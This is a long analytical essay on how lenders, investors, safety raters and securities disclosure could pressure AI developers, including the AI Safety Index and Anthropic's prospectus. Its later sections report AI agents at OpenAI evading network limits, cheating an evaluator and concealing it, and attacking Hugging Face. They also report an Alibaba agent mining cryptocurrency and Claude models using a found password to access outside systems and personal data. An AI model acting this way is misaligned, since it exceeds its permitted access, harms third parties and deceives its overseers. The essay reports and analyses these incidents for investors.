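Loans also fall due, so a company with a lot of debt has to keep finding lenders even if it builds nothing new. Switching lenders is often hard because a new bank lacks the knowledge of the borrower that the old bank built up over years, and may suspect that the old bank left for a good reason. Many lenders also work only in certain regions or with certain kinds of loan. Green and Vallee argue that exclusion can therefore work in debt markets even when a fairly small share of lenders takes part.

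### Banks and coal

Green and Vallee tested the effects of exclusion on the coal industry, which needs a lot of capital and raises much of it through banks. They matched 486 coal mining and power companies with 7,023 loans and 12,886 bonds from 2005 to 2021, and collected the coal policies of 82 banks. Banks that adopted such policies had previously provided about 60% of the industry's debt financing.

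The policies vary enormously, so the authors scored each one by the share of 14 kinds of coal financing that it forbids. The Japanese bank MUFG scores 0.14, because it bans little beyond new coal power plants and one type of mining. Barclays, whose policy tightens in steps until 2030, reaches 0.93. A company's exposure is then

Exposure = Σ (w × S)

where w is the share of its financing that each bank arranged between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed, and S is the current score of that bank's policy. A company that had raised 60% of its money through Barclays and 40% through MUFG would have an exposure of about 0.61 once both policies were fully in force. Using old relationships matters because a bank might otherwise appear to cut off a borrower that had simply stopped asking for loans.

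A rise of one standard deviation in exposure reduced a company's annual debt issuance by about 20%. Smaller companies, mining companies and those most dependent on coal lost the most. Companies showed no significant sign of replacing the money with loans from new banks or by selling shares. In 2020, Kevin Ball, chief financial officer of the mining company Whitehaven Coal, called its banking relationships strong. By 2023, he said coal producers found it "increasingly difficult" to attract outside funding.

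The fall in total dollars borrowed may be well below 20%. Many companies issue no debt in a given year, and the measure behind the 20% figure, the logarithm of one plus the amount issued, gives great weight to the difference between some borrowing and none. In separate tests, a company with higher exposure was 5.6% less likely to issue debt in a given year, but the amount it raised when it did issue showed no significant change. The effect was still real, since exposed companies also had less long-term debt on their balance sheets and fewer assets.

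Exposed companies also closed power plants sooner. After 2015, a plant whose owner had an exposure one standard deviation higher was 41% more likely to close in a given year. If 2% of plants would otherwise have closed each year, that would rise to about 2.8%. The same measure did not predict closures before 2015, which makes it less likely that these owners were already in decline. The policies avoided an estimated one gigaton of emissions from coal power plants, not counting emissions from whatever replaced them. The journal version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigaton for energy production.

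The study has other limits. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate. The data also don't reliably show whether a company's remaining banks lent more to make up for those that left. *Too-big-to-strand?* found that fossil fuel companies replaced bonds with bank loans as the risk of strict climate policy rose, which shows that they can switch between types of debt.

Other refusals to lend achieved less. Green and Vallee describe research on Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop businesses such as payday lenders. The affected companies replaced all of the lost credit, apparently because only a few banks took part. Bank policies against mountaintop-removal coal mining also had no effect, because the banks did not follow them. Banks that made broad climate promises cut their lending to polluters no more than other banks did. Other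 coal policies achieved more because they were specific, most of the industry's lenders adopted one, and those lenders largely kept to them.

### When dearer finance makes conduct worse

Even if exclusion raises a company's cost of capital, the company may respond by behaving worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2024) sorted listed companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest fifth emitted about 1,300 tons per million dollars of revenue, 261 times as much as the cleanest fifth, which emitted about 5 tons.

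When a dirty company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tons per million dollars of revenue over the next year. Dirty companies in financial distress increased theirs by roughly 40 to 75 tons. Clean companies' emissions hardly changed. The 2026 version of the paper (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) reaches the same conclusion.

The authors' explanation is that clean projects often pay off later than dirty ones. They value a project as

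PV = C / (r − g)

where C is next year's cash, r is the cost of capital and g is the rate at which the cash grows. Suppose a dirty project earns $8 million next year, growing by 2% a year, while a clean one needs new equipment and earns only $4 million, growing by 6%. At a cost of capital of 10%, both are worth $100 million. At 11%, the dirty project is worth about $89 million and the clean one $80 million, so a company that was indifferent now chooses the dirty one.

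Bad management could raise both a company's emissions and its cost of capital, so Hartzmark and Shue also looked at changes in the cost of capital that a single company does not control. In some years investors especially want dividends, which makes capital cheaper for companies that pay high dividends. In those years, dirty companies with high dividends cut their emissions by 43 more tons per million dollars of revenue than other dirty companies did. The difference was about 2.6% of their usual level.

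Most of these effects are modest. An extra 6.2 tons is about half a percent of what a typical dirty company emits, and distress adds roughly 3–6%. The effects are also measured per dollar of revenue. A company that shrinks by 10% and emits 5% more per dollar still emits about 5.5% less in total, so the findings are compatible with Green and Vallee's. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital reduces total emissions, and they leave open the net effect of sustainable investing.

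Investors could counter the problem by rewarding dirty companies that improve. But the paper finds that sustainable funds mostly reward large percentage cuts by companies that were already clean. Compared with the market, these funds underweight even the cleanest companies in dirty industries.

In *Money and Power*, Blonz, Howes and Weill (2025) found a related effect inside electricity companies. They linked bank loan records to individual power plants and used two natural experiments with taxes and subsidies. When coal generation became more expensive, the same companies invested less in new solar capacity, because money moves between a company's divisions. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it studied higher costs of running coal plants rather than lenders refusing to lend. It still suggests that pressure on one activity can take money from a better one in the same company.

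### Would a squeezed AI developer cut safety work?

The studies measured emissions and power plants, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The argument for it is that much safety work resembles the clean project. Research on controlling future models costs money now, and any commercial benefit comes late. A developer short of cash might keep the staff who serve paying customers but shorten the testing of its next model and release it early to bring in revenue, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

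The comparison is incomplete, however, because the harmful project in Hartzmark and Shue's example has quick returns, whereas training a more capable model, like safety research, costs a great deal up front and pays off later. A higher cost of capital should therefore discourage both the next large training run and the safety research, and push the company towards selling the models it already has. The likely result is fewer or smaller new models, each with less safety work behind it. An investor worried about routine misuse might accept that trade, but one who thinks a single badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe should be much more reluctant.

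Hartzmark and Shue estimate that a rise of 10 basis points in the cost of capital would increase a dirty company's emissions by about 0.05%. Exclusion will therefore do little to worsen conduct if it barely changes the cost of capital. The danger is greatest when investors push a developer close to running out of money.

A developer that needs money soon also has reason to avoid embarrassing failures that investors would hear about quickly, such as the Hugging Face attack, after which OpenAI postponed its listing. That need gives it little reason to study dangers that may appear only in later models.

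Investors can reduce the risk by being specific about what they refuse to fund. Of the bank policies that Green and Vallee studied, 82% distinguish new coal projects from existing ones, and 30% take account of whether the company has a plan to move away from carbon. A lender could similarly refuse to finance a new training cluster while lending for other purposes, or require minimum safety spending in the loan contract. The spending requirement is probably the better protection, because a developer that borrows for other purposes can move its own money to the cluster.

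### How AI compares with these industries

| | Substitutes for the lost money | Concentration of funders | Ability to self-finance | State support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, alcohol and gambling | Hedge funds, mutual funds, individuals and lenders | Low | Generally high | Low; US states sued tobacco companies |
| Companies in South Africa | Indifferent investors | Low | High, as most of their business was elsewhere | US legislators pressed them to leave |
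| Coal | Few that researchers could detect | High; banks with exit policies had provided 60% of debt | Low | Varied by country |
| AI developers | Many in a boom, including suppliers | High in private rounds, low after listing | Partial | Mixed |

Like coal companies, AI developers and data centre operators need a lot of capital and fund much of their construction with debt, so lenders are a more promising source of pressure than shareholders. But coal companies struggled because most of their lenders withdrew over a few years, whereas lenders are now putting more money into AI. If a few banks refused to lend to AI developers today, it would probably have about as little effect as Operation Choke Point did.

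A handful of cloud companies, chip companies and private asset managers provide or guarantee much of AI developers' funding. This concentration could help a coalition, because it would need agreement from far fewer institutions than the 82 banks with coal policies. But the cloud and chip companies also profit from selling to the developers they finance, which gives them a reason to continue that the coal banks did not have.

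Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for much of their construction from profits, so they are more like tobacco companies than coal companies. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was about 4% of its revenue, so losing outside funding would probably threaten its growth before its survival. But it cannot easily cut the spending it has already promised suppliers. A data centre operator that borrows heavily and depends on one or two customers is much less able to absorb a loss of funding.

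Coal plants and AI data centres also differ as investments. The average coal unit in Green and Vallee's sample was about 27 years old in 2014, and many owners may have needed little extra reason to close one. AI companies expect high returns from new data centres and will pay more to build them. Even if banks refused to finance AI as broadly as they refused coal, the effect might therefore be smaller.

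The coal study offers little evidence on whether a government would replace private lenders, because it compares companies within the same country, which removes the effect of any help the state gave to all of them. Government replacement of private money is a more serious possibility for AI. A government that wants unrestricted military use of AI, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, might fund developers that private investors had rejected on safety grounds. American limits on investment in Chinese AI face a similar problem if Beijing replaces the money.

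## Ratings of AI developers and how far they can be trusted

Checking whether an AI developer tests its models properly is much harder than checking whether a bank loan is for a new coal power plant, and few investors employ anyone who could do it. An outside rater could do the checking for many investors at once, provided that its grades measure the danger those investors care about and are available before they invest.

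### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest current rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published on 7 July 2026, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

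Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and whether outsiders may run their own tests. Current Harms (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use. Safety Frameworks (4) covers each developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply to which model capabilities. Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing (10) covers openness and lobbying.

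Most of the evidence came from public documents dated up to 3 June. The institute also sent each company a survey on 20 April. Seven academics and governance experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew about. They graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. They used no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could decide that one incident mattered more than everything else.

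The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades into numbers on the scale US universities use, where an A is 4.0, a B+ is 3.3 and an F is 0. It averages these numbers to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. If three reviewers gave a company C, C+ and B− in one domain, its score for that domain would be (2.0 + 2.3 + 2.7) / 3, or 2.33.

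| Company | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
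| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− | No |

Anthropic's overall grade is a C+, the highest of the nine developers. Reviewers were harshest on Existential Safety, where one called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

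### Small differences and different weights

The letter grades appear to be rounded down. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. It now has 2.28 and a C. Such a small fall may mean nothing. If five reviewers grade a domain and one marks OpenAI one step lower, say C instead of C+, the overall score drops by 0.01. Three such changes would account for the drop from C+ to C, and the panel also gained a member between the two editions.

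Rounding scores to letter grades loses more information at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7. Averaging the letter grades in the table would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, by 0.68 to 0.57, but the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01.

An investor may also care about some domains more than others, which matters when comparing Z.ai and xAI because their strengths differ. Each company's letter grades and overall score limit what its domain scores can be. Z.ai's overall score is 0.88, so its six domain scores must add up to about 5.28 (6 × 0.88). Its C− in Current Harms means a score between 1.7 and 2.0, so the other five add up to between 3.28 and 3.58, an average of 0.66 to 0.72. The same method gives the ranges for xAI.

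| Weights | Z.ai | xAI | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six domains equally, as published | 0.88 | 0.65 | Z.ai |
| Current Harms left out | 0.66–0.72 | 0.64–0.78 | Unclear |
| Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks only | 0.35–0.85 | 0.85–1.15 | xAI |

The order in which an investor ranks two developers can reverse depending on the criteria used. xAI failed Current Harms after its Grok model generated, by researchers' estimates, about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including some 23,000 depicting children. Unlike Z.ai, however, xAI has published a safety framework, although reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". An investor who objects to abuses that have already happened would rank Z.ai higher, while one who looks only at preparation for dangerous capabilities would rank xAI higher.

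The order at the top depends less on the weights. OpenAI leads Anthropic only in Risk Assessment, where both have a C+, so its lead must be smaller than 0.4. Even with a lead of 0.4, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if Risk Assessment made up more than about 57% of the total weight.

### What silence does to a score

The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that did not. Companies with good practices are probably more willing to describe them. But not answering also lowers a score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, which they need not do, going from an F to an A on that indicator would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would raise xAI's overall score from 0.65 to 0.72 and its grade from an F to a D−.

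When a company doesn't answer the survey, reviewers also have less to give it credit for. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 when it stopped. By letter grades, about three-quarters of the fall came in Governance and Information Sharing. Sixteen survey questions cover whistleblowing policies, which count toward Governance and which companies often keep private. Reviewers had other criticisms of xAI, including its lack of any visible safety team, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the missing answers.

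Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and fit with their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models but scored higher, so openness alone does not explain why Mistral came last.

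Raters have no neutral way to score a company that refuses to answer their survey. If a rater ignores missing evidence, a company with bad practices gains by saying nothing. If the rater counts it as zero, the score partly measures how well the company gets on with the rater. Publishing two scores, one with the survey answers and one without, would at least let investors see the difference. Five of eight companies answered the previous survey, according to Fortune (2025), so the response rate has not improved recently.

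### Other ratings of developers

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published every score with supporting quotations and reasons.

Anthropic again came first, but with only 34%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion.

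This rating measures whether a developer has made written commitments, not how good they are or whether the developer keeps them. A developer could therefore raise its score by promising an audit it never carries out.

The two ratings agree on the leader, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. An error in that evidence could affect both ratings.

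Two other trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025, so they are too old to inform a decision about a company's current models. Raters may also have less information in future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency about foundation models, the general-purpose models these companies build, declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

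### ESG ratings and compute suppliers

Many asset managers already buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which grade listed companies on matters such as pollution, labour practices and board independence. These ratings cover large AI companies, but mostly for reasons other than AI risk.

In October 2023, Morningstar's *Beware of the ESG Risks in These 8 AI Companies* used ratings from Sustainalytics, which Morningstar owns, and identified four issues as most relevant to AI: business ethics, carbon emissions from the company's own operations, data privacy and security, and product governance. Sustainalytics rated each company's management of these issues as weak, average or strong. Taking share prices into account as well, the article favoured Microsoft and the chip companies AMD and ASML over Amazon and Meta.

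Product governance includes product safety, so a rater could in theory use it to examine whether a model helps people build weapons. The article instead describes badly managed innovation that might disappoint customers. The risk it describes is harm to a company's future cash flows, which is close to the private return E(X) in Moreira Tomei and colleagues' formula. A developer could therefore have a strong ESG rating even if its model puts strangers in serious danger. The article is three years old, and Sustainalytics may have changed its methods since then. Investors should check what an ESG rating covers before using it to screen for AI safety.

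None of these schemes scores compute suppliers on which AI developers they serve. The AI Safety Index includes Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, which both belong to groups that sell cloud capacity, but grades them mainly on their own models and policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the twelve, but they too are included as developers rather than as compute suppliers.

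The index's indicator on military use comes closest to assessing a company by its customers. The evidence on Google includes a $1.2 billion contract, held jointly with Amazon, to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military, and a place on the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud programme. But if a cloud company dropped a careful AI developer as a customer and took on a reckless one, these ratings would not clearly require a lower grade.

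A customer score would be easy to design. Like Green and Vallee's measure of exposure to coal policies, it could be a weighted sum,

Supplier score = Σ (w × G)

where w is the share of the supplier's AI computing that each developer uses and G is that developer's grade. A supplier that rented 70% to Anthropic and 30% to xAI would score about 2.06. The difficulty is finding out w, since suppliers rarely publish how much each customer uses.

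### Why raters disagree

Research on ESG ratings suggests how much new ratings of AI developers might differ. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters. An earlier version of the study covered five and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan. At that level, one rater's scores account for only about 37% of the variation in another's, far less than with credit ratings.

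Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into common categories and traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in measurement caused 56% of the divergence. Raters assess the same thing in different ways, for instance by judging labour practices from a company's policies or from the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, meaning what each rater includes, caused 38%. One rater may count lobbying, for example, while another does not. Differences in weight, or how much each item counts in the final score, caused only 6%.

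Ratings of AI developers differ in all these ways. The index includes military use and SaferAI does not, which is a difference in scope. Raters could also measure the same document differently. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, and now says only that it would consider a pause, depending on its competitors. One reviewer for the index said this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still received the best grade in that domain. A rater who cared most about broken promises could rate Anthropic much lower on the same framework.

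Changing the weights reversed the order of Z.ai and xAI. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, this exercise understates the problem, because raters would probably disagree more often over how to measure the same conduct than over how to weight it.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's general opinion of a company influences the company's marks in particular categories. A reviewer who admires a developer's research might grade its whistleblowing policy more generously. The AI Safety Index could have this problem, because the same reviewer may grade a company in several domains. Outsiders cannot test for it while individual grades remain confidential.

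Ratings can be useful even when raters disagree. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores still contain useful information, especially about share returns. Using several raters helps most when their errors are independent. SaferAI and the index draw on some of the same evidence, so combining their ratings may help less.

An investor can eventually check a credit rating against whether the borrower defaulted. Berg (2025) points out in *Aggregate Confusion* that ESG ratings have no single outcome to check against, and expects raters to keep disagreeing. Ratings of AI developers have the same problem, and the worst outcomes they are meant to warn about have not happened. Investors can partly check these ratings against smaller incidents.

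### The incidents of May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions during training and cybersecurity tests. They communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. When OpenAI wiped the message board they had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes this account from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations.

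The table compares the events with the index's timetable. The dates of the attack on Hugging Face come from OpenAI's incident report, published in August.

| Date | What had happened | What OpenAI had understood | What was public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June: evidence for the index closed | Agents had sent unauthorised network traffic | Engineers had seen some of it in May but missed its wider significance | Apparently nothing |
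| 7 July: the index appeared | The attack on Hugging Face was still four days away | Probably little more, depending on how far an audit in July had got | Apparently nothing |
| 20 July | The attack of 11–13 July was over | Its own agents had probably carried it out | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July |

Updating the index every day would have made little difference before mid-July, because a survey cannot collect information that a company does not yet have. The longest delay was inside OpenAI, where about two months passed between the first sightings and the audit that explained them.

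The reviewers had noticed a related weakness. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after its own staff had used the model widely, and the Future of Life Institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI still came first in Risk Assessment, mainly because of its wide range of tests, but an investor could easily have taken that ranking as reassurance about how the tests were run.

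Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. So the two highest-rated developers both had serious failures that their July grades did not reflect. This may be partly because they build the most capable models and because Anthropic searched its records. A lower-rated company that has never done so would have no such cases to report, even if some had occurred.

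For this reason, a rating that only subtracted marks for each known incident would reward companies for not looking for incidents. The reviewers did better with Alibaba, counting an incident but giving the company credit for its response. During training, an Alibaba agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall caught it, and its researchers described the episode in a paper.

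Grades also age between editions. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still displayed the summer edition on its home page. Anyone who consulted that edition before buying shares in Anthropic's November listing relied on evidence about five months old.

### Who pays the raters

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index volunteered, and the institute chose them partly for having no conflicts of interest. The more obvious worry is that the institute itself campaigns on AI and invites visitors to its website to take action. Axios notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns.

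One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could lose marks here for disagreeing with a policy, regardless of its own safeguards. If no company has endorsed the statement, the indicator lowers every grade without changing the ranking. Generally harsh grading would have the same effect. Lower grades matter much more to an investor who excludes every company below a C than to one who buys whichever company ranks highest.

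ESG raters have commercial clients, and MIT Sloan describes interested parties contracting with one or more agencies for their ratings. A rater paid by investors has less reason to please the companies it grades, but it will tend to measure what its clients ask for, which has mostly been financial risk. Individual authors can have interests too. Morningstar's article discloses that its author or authors own shares in at least one of the companies discussed.

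Conflicts of interest can also affect the evidence that raters use. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer payment to outside organisations that test their models, and other developers disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. Someone has to pay for skilled testing, but a tester who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and any resulting bias can carry over into ratings that rely on those tests. The Future of Life Institute's latest survey includes new questions about financial and governance ties between developers and their testers.

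### Turning a grade into an investment rule

Suppose a pension fund holds only developers that score at least 2.0. Google DeepMind passes with 2.01. With five reviewers per domain, as assumed earlier, its score would fall to 1.99 if two of them marked it one step lower, and the fund would have to sell. A sensible threshold needs some slack, so the fund might buy at 2.0 or above and sell only if the score stays below 1.8 for two editions in a row.

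The fund could also set a minimum grade for the domain it cares about most, but requiring a C in Existential Safety would exclude all nine companies and give none of them much reason to improve. The 51% that Stelling and colleagues calculated is a better guide to what the fund can demand now, because at least one company already follows each practice counted in it.

The rule must also state which shares the grade applies to. Nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, so a fund that acts on DeepMind's grade has to hold or sell shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which mostly does other things.

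Publishing ratings twice a year works for slow-moving policies but not for events like the attack on Hugging Face. After a serious incident, the fund could suspend new purchases of the company's securities until the rater had reviewed the incident. The suspension should be shorter if the company found and reported the problem itself than if outsiders exposed it, so that companies aren't punished for honesty.

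Once large sums depend on a grade, companies will want to appeal. The Future of Life Institute provides an email address for corrections and publishes much of its evidence, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so a company cannot see which reviewer marked it down. SaferAI gives reasons for its 780 scores, which would make them easier to contest. An appeal would also need a deadline and a judge who had not taken part in the original grading.

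More detailed criteria carry their own risk, because companies then know exactly what to write. Berg and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings partly because companies could manipulate a fixed measure. In a 2025 article, Berg prefers standardising what companies disclose and leaving raters free to interpret it, which seems right for AI as well. Investors could then compare several raters' opinions of the same facts.

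Finally, someone has to audit both the rating and the facts behind it. The scorecard in the July report gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it gives a C+, so a fund that required at least a C+ could not have been sure whether OpenAI passed. More seriously, the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also cannot assess how well a developer protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. An auditor with access to OpenAI's network logs in May could have asked about the unauthorised traffic, which a reviewer had no way of discovering from published documents.

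## What company filings tell investors

Raters depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Securities law can force a company to disclose more, and it lets investors sue if the disclosures are false. But it is meant to protect people who buy shares, not people whom a company's products might harm.

### When a company must disclose a risk

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to describe the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. If the description is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages.

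The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, because it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. This test is harder to apply to a disaster that may never happen than to last year's profits. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which involved a company that had denied being in merger talks, the court said to weigh both the probability of an event and its magnitude for the company.

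The court set no threshold, but an example shows roughly how the test works. Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion faces a 2% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, only 0.2% of the company's value. But almost any shareholder would care about losing a tenth of that value, so a court could well find the risk material. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance of an accident that destroys the company. The expected loss to shareholders is $1 billion, whether the accident kills a hundred people or a hundred million. The test can make a company disclose that a catastrophe is possible, but it gives the company little reason to explain how bad the catastrophe would be for everyone else.

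A company does not have to publish every material fact. The Supreme Court said in *Basic* that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak. The SEC's rules create that duty by requiring companies to disclose specific items and to add whatever is needed to keep those disclosures from misleading people. Regulation S-K has no item for an AI developer's safety test results or safety spending.

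### Liability for false statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sold under a false or incomplete registration statement sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, and each had a legal reason to check its registration statement.

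The law limits damages by measuring an investor's loss from no higher than the offering price. Someone who bought Anthropic shares at the offering price of $83 and sold them for $60 after a false statement came to light could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who paid $97.17 at the end of the first day of trading and also sold for $60 could claim no more than that. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the loss.

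Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud, also covers private sales of shares, but an investor who sues must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaches the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company said misleading.

Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because courts are less likely to find an optimistic statement misleading if specific warnings accompany it. A warning gives less protection if it describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without revealing that it had found one in its Google+ social network.

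### How little a private company must publish

A private company that raises money from professional investors usually files only Form D, a short notice that names its executives and directors and gives the amount it is raising. The form contains no financial statements or description of risks. Large investors can negotiate for more information, but they usually have to keep it confidential.

Companies can keep most of this secrecy until shortly before they list. SEC procedures require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where it markets the shares, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC and had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It published the prospectus on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. Outside investors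 therefore had less than four weeks to study a document that Anthropic and the SEC had been working on for nearly five months.

The company must publish its confidential drafts by the same deadline. An investor can compare them with the final version to see which warnings the company added, softened or removed.

OpenAI has no such deadline while it stays private. It published a report on the attack on Hugging Face, but no prospectus rule determined what the report had to cover.

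### Anthropic's warnings

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The section contains more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Long lists of risks are normal, as Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, but some of the risks Anthropic lists are much less so.

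Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a lot of autonomy. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company says it tries to reduce these risks but cannot promise to succeed. An investor applying the test from *Basic* would also want a probability. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems aligned with their makers' intentions, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. Many investors would think this far too high, but it shows how seriously a senior employee takes the warning.

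Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger. He objects that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. News coverage can easily give the opposite impression because it picks out a few alarming phrases from a very long text.

Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a problem for Moreira Tomei and colleagues' proposal to reward careful developers through insurance premiums. Insurers could still charge careful developers less to cover moderate losses, but premiums cannot reflect the worst cases if nobody will insure them.

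Other warnings concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Anthropic says that flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect or correct, and that new models might arrive faster than it can evaluate them, CBS News reports. In its amended filing of 2 November, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Writing code is only part of AI research, so the figure doesn't show that Claude can build its own successor.

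In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors should not assume that management will try to avoid this risk. A fund that objects to automated AI research would be objecting to the company's main strategy, which talks with management are unlikely to change.

### Incidents that had already happened

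Anthropic reported that four of its models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight or coordinating with each other.

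NDTV describes these failures as previously undisclosed, but they may overlap with the four cases Anthropic had already found by searching its test records. Even so, details such as session length help an investor judge how well the company monitors its tests, since a 34-hour session suggests that nobody was watching closely.

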